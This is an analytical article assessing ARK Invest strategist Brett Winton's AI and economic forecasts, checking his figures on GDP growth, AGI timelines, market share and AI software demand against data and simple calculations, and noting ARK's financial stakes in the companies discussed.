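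AI could spread faster than railways did, since a company can start using a new model the day it comes out. Growth of 4% or 5% in the early 2030s would be extraordinary but is quite possible. Growth of 7.3% in 2030 is very unlikely, and an average above 7% for 2026–2030 is close to impossible.

### Will innovation make up 60% of the stock market?

In the 2022 announcement of his promotion, Winton forecast that ARK's five innovation platforms would grow from less than 10% of the value of the world's public stock markets to more than 60% by 2030. Wood gave the same forecast in dollars, from $7–8 trillion to more than $200 trillion. ARK Invest had published the dollar figure about a year earlier, in November 2021, as a ten-year forecast.

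ARK has kept the 60% in later editions, but much around it has changed.

| Published | Share at the time | Forecast share in 2030 | Forecast growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | under 10% | over 60% | – |
| January 2024 | 16% | over 60% | 42% |
| Early 2025 | – | over two-thirds | 38% |
| January 2026 | at least 21% (implied) | over 60% | 35% |

Family Wealth Report gave the figures for 2025. The 21% is calculated from Winton's latest growth rates of 35% a year for innovation and -4% a year for everything else.

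On these figures, the share has at least doubled since 2022, but part of the rise comes from a wider definition. In January 2023 ARK forecast that innovative companies would grow by 40% a year to reach $200 trillion by 2030, according to Fortune (2023). That implies they were worth almost $14 trillion at the start, nearly twice what Wood had said four months earlier. Share prices had not doubled in the meantime, so ARK had evidently started to count more assets. The original claim covered only public companies, but the 2024 forecast included cryptocurrencies, and the 2026 one also includes large private start-ups.

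The forecast for the rest of the market has changed even more. In 2024 ARK expected the value of other companies to rise from $98 trillion to $140 trillion by 2030. It now expects them to lose nearly a fifth of their value in five years, during what would be the greatest economic boom in history. New competition would certainly hurt some established companies, but many others would sell more to richer customers and use AI to cut their costs. Winton's latest rates also imply that the whole market will grow by about 10% a year, compared with 17% in the 2024 edition. The expected value of innovation has therefore probably fallen well below the $220 trillion ARK forecast in 2024, even though the headline percentage is the same.

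Winton defends the 60% with another railway comparison, saying that railways made up more than 60% of the value of the American stock market in 1870. Railways did dominate the market then, but few other industries had listed shares, and families or partners owned most farms, shops and factories. Today's market already includes banks, drug companies, oil producers and retailers, so innovative companies would have to outgrow all of them.

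By ARK's own count, innovation grew 20% a year from 2020 to 2025, while the rest of the market grew 4.3% a year. If both kept growing at those rates, innovation would make up about 35% of the market in 2030.

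## Podcasts, @wintonARK and public statements on AI

Between editions of *Big Ideas*, Winton argues for his forecasts on two ARK podcasts, on X, and as a guest on other shows. He is one of several hosts of ARK's interview podcast, *FYI – For Your Innovation*. On ARK Invest's *An Artificial Intelligence Conversation with Andrew Ng* (2024), he and Charles Roberts, ARK's chief investment strategist, interviewed Ng, an AI researcher who had worked at Google and Baidu. Ng said that a few people had been wrongly announcing for 10 to 15 years that AI was hitting a wall. The *FYI* episode list also shows Winton interviewing OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, in December 2024, and Aaron Levie, who runs the cloud-storage company Box, in March 2025. Guests like these know the industry well, but most sell AI or invest in it, so they have little reason to challenge a host who forecasts huge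 demand for it.

ARK makes *The Brainstorm*, a weekly discussion of technology news on the same feed, with the media company WOLF and the investing app Public. Nicholas Grous and Sam Korus hosted it at first, and Winton was an occasional guest, appearing on 5 of the 16 episodes between October 2024 and early March 2025. A year later he was a regular. ARK Invest's *The ARK Podcast* lists him with Grous and Korus on five of the six episodes from 19 March to 23 April 2026. He took part in all six from mid-October to mid-November 2026, according to the latest notes for ARK Invest's *FYI*. Those episodes covered Anthropic's filing to sell shares, borrowing by data-centre companies, the US midterm elections, SpaceX, and whether businesses will keep spending more on AI.

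ARK's episode notes paraphrase these discussions and often don't identify the speaker, so they are better evidence of the topics than of Winton's exact views. They do show disagreement, as in November, when Grous argued that established technology companies would get time to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic and Winton argued that they would not.

Winton has appeared on several podcasts outside ARK, including RiskReversal Pod in August 2025, where hosts can press him harder. But his boldest claims about AI are on X, and three of his posts there are detailed enough to test.

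### The AGI post

On 17 May 2022, Winton posted a chart and wrote that the estimated time to artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen by 60–70% in two months. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at a human level, though definitions vary a lot. He added that the news implied a roughly 100-fold change in the present value of GDP.

The estimates very probably came from Metaculus, a site that combines the predictions of volunteer forecasters. ARK Invest credited Metaculus for a similar chart in 2024, in which the expected wait for AGI fell from 80 years to eight. Metaculus had two AGI questions. The easier one, which Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI* (2022) describes in detail, required a single system to do well on the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, among other tasks. The harder one required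 the system to get through a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, and to assemble a model car from instructions.

Winton's numbers fit the easier question. Forecasters had expected such a system in October 2042, about 20 years away, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Cutting 20 years by 60–70% leaves six to eight years, which points to 2028–2030. New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) recorded a forecast of January 2029 in June 2022. If this question was his source, Winton's "AGI" was much weaker than the name suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) warned a month before his post that a system could meet the definition without being equivalent to a human. An AI that does well in exams and video games is impressive, but it would not necessarily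 transform GDP.

The forecasts were also volatile. Astral Codex Ten noted that the forecast for the easier question had stood at 2033 before, so part of the fall was a return to an earlier level. On 19 April, the forecast date moved five months earlier in under three hours. The table shows the median forecast for each question over time.

| Date of forecast | Easier question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
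| Spring 2022, before the fall | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| June 2022 | late 2028 to early 2029 | – |
| December 2022 | October 2027 | – |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Mid-2025 | February 2027 | July 2033 |

The mid-2025 dates appear beside Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), a question about what the site's best forecasters would think two years later. In July 2022, those forecasters expected AGI in June 2030.

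Winton was right to treat the fall as important in his 2022 post. Both forecasts moved back slightly after 2023 but stayed far from their old levels. AI has since advanced far beyond the exam questions in these tests. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released 722 mathematical proofs, which Winton and his co-hosts discussed on *The Brainstorm*.

### Can the value of GDP rise 100-fold?

The 100-fold figure is much harder to defend. A present value is what future income is worth today, given that people would rather have money sooner and with less risk. At a discount rate of 10%, $110 due in a year is worth $100 now. A payment of $100 is worth about $51 now if it is due in seven years, and only $15 if it is due in 20. For income that grows at a steady rate forever, the formula is

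PV = G / (r − g)

where G is next year's income, r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate. With growth of 3% and a discount rate of 10%, the present value of world GDP is about 14 times next year's GDP.

Suppose AGI sets off an economic boom, and forecasters move its start from 2042 to 2029. Each year of the boom now comes 13 years sooner, so investors discount it less. But the boom also starts from a smaller economy, with 13 fewer years of ordinary growth behind it. Together, these effects multiply the value of the boom by (1.10/1.03)^13, or about 2.4. This multiple doesn't depend on the size of the boom, provided the boom has the same shape whenever it starts. On the harder question, where a fall of 65% would bring AGI forward by about 23 years, the value is multiplied by about 4.5.

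So changing the date doesn't bring the result anywhere near 100. Reaching Winton's figure would take an enormous boom that the old valuation left out. For example, it would work if the world economy grew 3% a year until 2029, 40% a year for the next 20 years, and 3% a year after that. By 2049 the economy would be about 1,000 times its size in 2022. If growth stayed above 10% forever, the present value would be infinite, so the formula would be useless.

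A fixed discount rate doesn't make much sense in such a world either. People who expected to be vastly richer in ten years would save less and borrow more now, which would push interest rates up and the present value down. Winton may have meant the figure only as a rough way of saying that AGI mattered more than the rest of that month's economic news, which is a reasonable view, but the number doesn't support it.

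### Wood's reply

Five days later, Wood replied to the post that within 6 to 12 years, breakthroughs in AGI could speed up GDP growth from 3–5% a year to 30–50%. The Deep Dive (2022) reproduced her reply and some of the mockery that followed. One user called her a "Hype Machine", and another asked to see research on growth like that in any country, or on any planet. Mike Regan asked how AGI could double all productivity every two years, which is equivalent to growth of 41% a year. He added that GDP does grow that fast during hyperinflation if it isn't adjusted for inflation. Others brought up her funds' losses, according to TipRanks' *Cathie Wood Trolled for Her Tweet on General AI*.

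The 30–50% growth forecast is Wood's, not Winton's. But Winton's 100-fold figure requires growth in about the same range, so the two were apparently thinking along similar lines. He later forecast much lower growth of 7% in 2030.

Wood herself may have meant something smaller. Soon afterwards she told a Bloomberg interviewer that AI would increase world GDP by 50% over the next decade, according to *ARK’s Cathie Wood Sees 50% GDP Increase Over Next Decade* (2022). That is only about 4% a year. Growth of 30% a year for a decade would make the economy almost 14 times as large, so either she changed her forecast greatly within weeks or someone misstated it.

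Her forecast covers 2028 to 2034, so it isn't due yet. Outside forecasters have given it very little chance. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in 2022 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, saw a 3.8% chance of even one year of world growth above 15% by 2070. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, didn't expect even 5% growth in the United States until 2055–2060. AI has since improved faster than many superforecasters expected, so 3.8% is probably too low now. Still, 30% annual growth by 2034 is very unlikely, because it would double the economy, including its houses, power stations and farms, in under three years.

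### Google and its search business

In November 2023 Winton posted that Google was trapped by its search business. The idea is that a successful company can lose money by using a new technology it already has. Google earns most of its revenue from advertising, much of it next to search results. A chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to click on ads, and at the time each answer also cost much more to produce than a page of links. OpenAI had no search business to protect. Many investors shared Winton's worry, which was sensible a year after ChatGPT came out.

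So far it has turned out wrong. Google's search revenue rose from about $175 billion in 2023 to more than $220 billion in 2025, even as the company put AI answers above its links. Its Gemini models now compete with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Business Observer reported that Winton, speaking in Florida in May 2026, cited Google's announcement that it was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, seven times as many as a year earlier. Tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. The count doesn't show how much money Google makes from them, since the company can run AI in its own free products. But Google wouldn't have increased its use of AI sevenfold in a year if it couldn't afford to.

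Search could still decline later, and in a November 2026 podcast episode Winton and his co-hosts discussed whether it was past its peak. According to ARK Invest, he also argued that the economics of AI would turn companies hoping to compete with the leading labs into vendors to those labs, presumably selling them computing power. That could be a good business for Google, which designs its own AI chips. This differs from his 2023 argument, because a company that profits from its rivals' growth isn't trapped in the same way.

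### $13 trillion of AI software

In October 2024 Winton put demand for AI software in 2030 at $13 trillion. His inputs were $30 trillion in wages, a 4.5-fold gain in productivity, and a 10% share of the value for software companies. The sum is

$30 trillion × 4.5 × 0.10 = $13.5 trillion

which is close to his figure. But $135 trillion, the amount before taking the 10%, is everything the workers would produce, including the $30 trillion's worth that they could produce without AI. Software companies can hardly charge for that part. A tenth of the gain alone is $10.5 trillion.

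The $30 trillion figure is the most believable input. The world economy was worth about $110 trillion in 2024, and roughly half of that went to workers. Knowledge workers, who mostly handle information, earn more than average, so they could plausibly account for over half of the world's wages.

The productivity gain is much more doubtful. ARK had forecast in early 2023 that AI could quadruple knowledge workers' productivity by the end of the decade, according to Fortune's *Ark Cathie Wood predicts these innovations will soar in value* (2023). Reaching 4.5 times the 2024 level by 2030 would take growth of about 28% a year, while American workers' productivity usually grows about 2%. Some programmers may already have gained that much on certain tasks, but for the forecast to be right, the average gain would have to be that large across lawyers, managers, teachers and everyone else, and across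 all their work, including meetings.

Winton's estimate also clashes with ARK's own growth forecast. If the world economy grew 7% a year from 2024 to 2030, it would gain about $55 trillion, but his calculation has knowledge workers alone adding $105 trillion. The two could be reconciled if prices fell, so that the world got 4.5 times as much legal advice and accounting but paid much less for each piece. If prices fell by two-thirds, the work would be worth $45 trillion, and a tenth of that is $4.5 trillion rather than $13 trillion. Winton could be right about either the productivity gain or the $13 trillion, but it is hard to see how both could happen by 2030.

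Current business spending provides another test. In November 2026, Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the business-payments company Ramp, presented data from 80,000 businesses on *The Brainstorm*. The median firm spent $15 per employee per month on AI, while the top 1% spent $7,000 to $10,000. Winton's $13 trillion is 43% of the $30 trillion in wages, so an employer would pay about $2,900 a month for AI software for someone earning $80,000 a year. The top 1% already spend more than twice that, but the median firm would have to raise its spending nearly 200-fold in about four years.

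Kharazian also found that the heaviest users were slowing their spending, even as they used more tokens. According to ARK Invest's summary, Winton replied that three months isn't a trend, that prices had halved over the same period, and that the gap between the median firm and the top 1% was "the whole story". He had a point about prices, because a firm whose bill stays flat while prices halve is buying twice as much. But his forecast was in dollars, so each time the price halves, customers have to more than double their use for the market to grow.

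Interest in AI is strong. Winton said in May 2026 that about 20% of the world's smartphone users had adopted an AI chatbot, nearly twice as fast as people adopted the internet. The best AI companies are also growing at rates that would have sounded absurd a few years ago. In October, the *Brainstorm* hosts discussed Anthropic's growth slowing to 340%. A market of $1–2 trillion in 2030 seems well within reach, and would match or exceed the world's total spending on software in 2024. But a $13 trillion market, which would be about a tenth of the world economy and similar to global spending on health care, is very unlikely by 2030, though it could happen later.

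### AI risk

Winton has said much less in public about AI's dangers than about its profits. The most relevant title on ARK Invest's feed is *Mythos And AI Safety* (2026), a 23-minute *Brainstorm* episode from April. Anthropic had just withheld its Mythos model from general release so that large companies could patch weaknesses in their software first. The hosts discussed whether this was a real safety measure or a marketing tactic, along with computing shortages and new kinds of social network. Winton took part, but ARK doesn't say who took which side. Epoch AI later found that the model was much better at exploiting software flaws, which makes it hard to dismiss the delay as marketing.

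Winton made his clearest statement on AI on the podcast *The Wolf of All Streets* in October 2026. He described a case in which AI corrupts a bank's ledger, according to EconoTimes' *Winton Sees Bitcoin (BTC) as a Hedge Amid AI Capital Demand*. Nobody would be sure who owed money to whom, and local business could stall. If the bank were large enough, the trouble could spread to global finance. He contrasted this with a theft from a cryptocurrency exchange, where people could lose a great deal but could still work out who controlled the remaining coins.

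The danger is real, but a crude attack probably wouldn't succeed, because banks keep backups and most payments between banks leave a record at both ends. An attacker would have to change entries slowly, so that the errors reached the backups before anyone noticed. A capable AI might make such patient, well-disguised work easier, so Winton's scenario deserves attention from bank regulators.

Bitcoin is a less convincing remedy. Thousands of computers hold copies of its ledger, so it is very hard to scramble. But people who buy through an exchange depend on the exchange's internal records, just as depositors depend on a bank's. The shared ledger mostly protects people who hold their own keys. Winton acknowledged that hackers have also attacked the systems behind personal wallets, and that many people can't keep up with every weakness.

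Most other recent discussions of risk on *The Brainstorm* have been about companies. In October the hosts debated whether a major AI-enabled cyberattack would help or hurt the leading labs, and in November they asked who would benefit from federal AI regulation. These are natural questions for investors, but none of ARK's episode notes from those two months mentions the possibility of people losing control of advanced AI, which many researchers consider the gravest risk. Winton's statements are therefore of little use for judging how dangerous AI is.

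### What ARK owns

ARK has a financial interest in many of the companies Winton discusses because its funds hold their shares. By the end of 2024, the ARK Venture Fund, on whose investment committee he sits, had invested in OpenAI, Anthropic, and Elon Musk's xAI and SpaceX. That December, Winton and Wood interviewed the finance chief of OpenAI, which their own investors partly owned. In November 2026, Winton and two colleagues interviewed an executive of the rocket company Stoke Space, which is also in ARK's venture portfolio. ARK was open about its stake, and the hosts explained near the start of the interview why they had invested.

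ARK's financial interest is easier to miss in ordinary conversation. SpaceX was a main topic in three of the six *Brainstorm* episodes from mid-October to mid-November. In one of them, according to ARK Invest, Winton argued that Tesla had unveiled its new Roadster largely to promote a possible merger with SpaceX. ARK has owned shares in both companies for years. It also sells a bitcoin fund, so his bank scenario ends with a reason to buy one of ARK's products.

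But Winton doesn't always say what would suit ARK, which has a bitcoin fund to sell. In January 2023 he said that crypto assets would stand out for their "scarcity in an age of abundance" as AI and other technologies made most things cheaper, according to The Block's *ARK Chief Futurist Brett Winton sees crypto divergence in age of AI* (2023). By October 2026, though, he was also warning that data centres were drawing capital away from bitcoin and other assets with no immediate payoff.

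ARK's usual defence is that publishing exposes its work to correction. This holds for the software post, because Winton gave the inputs and anyone can redo the calculation. It also fits the episode with Kharazian, who used data that ARK didn't control to challenge a view the firm has invested in. The defence is weaker for the 100-fold claim, because readers have to guess the growth path, and for most podcast remarks, which come without a model to check.
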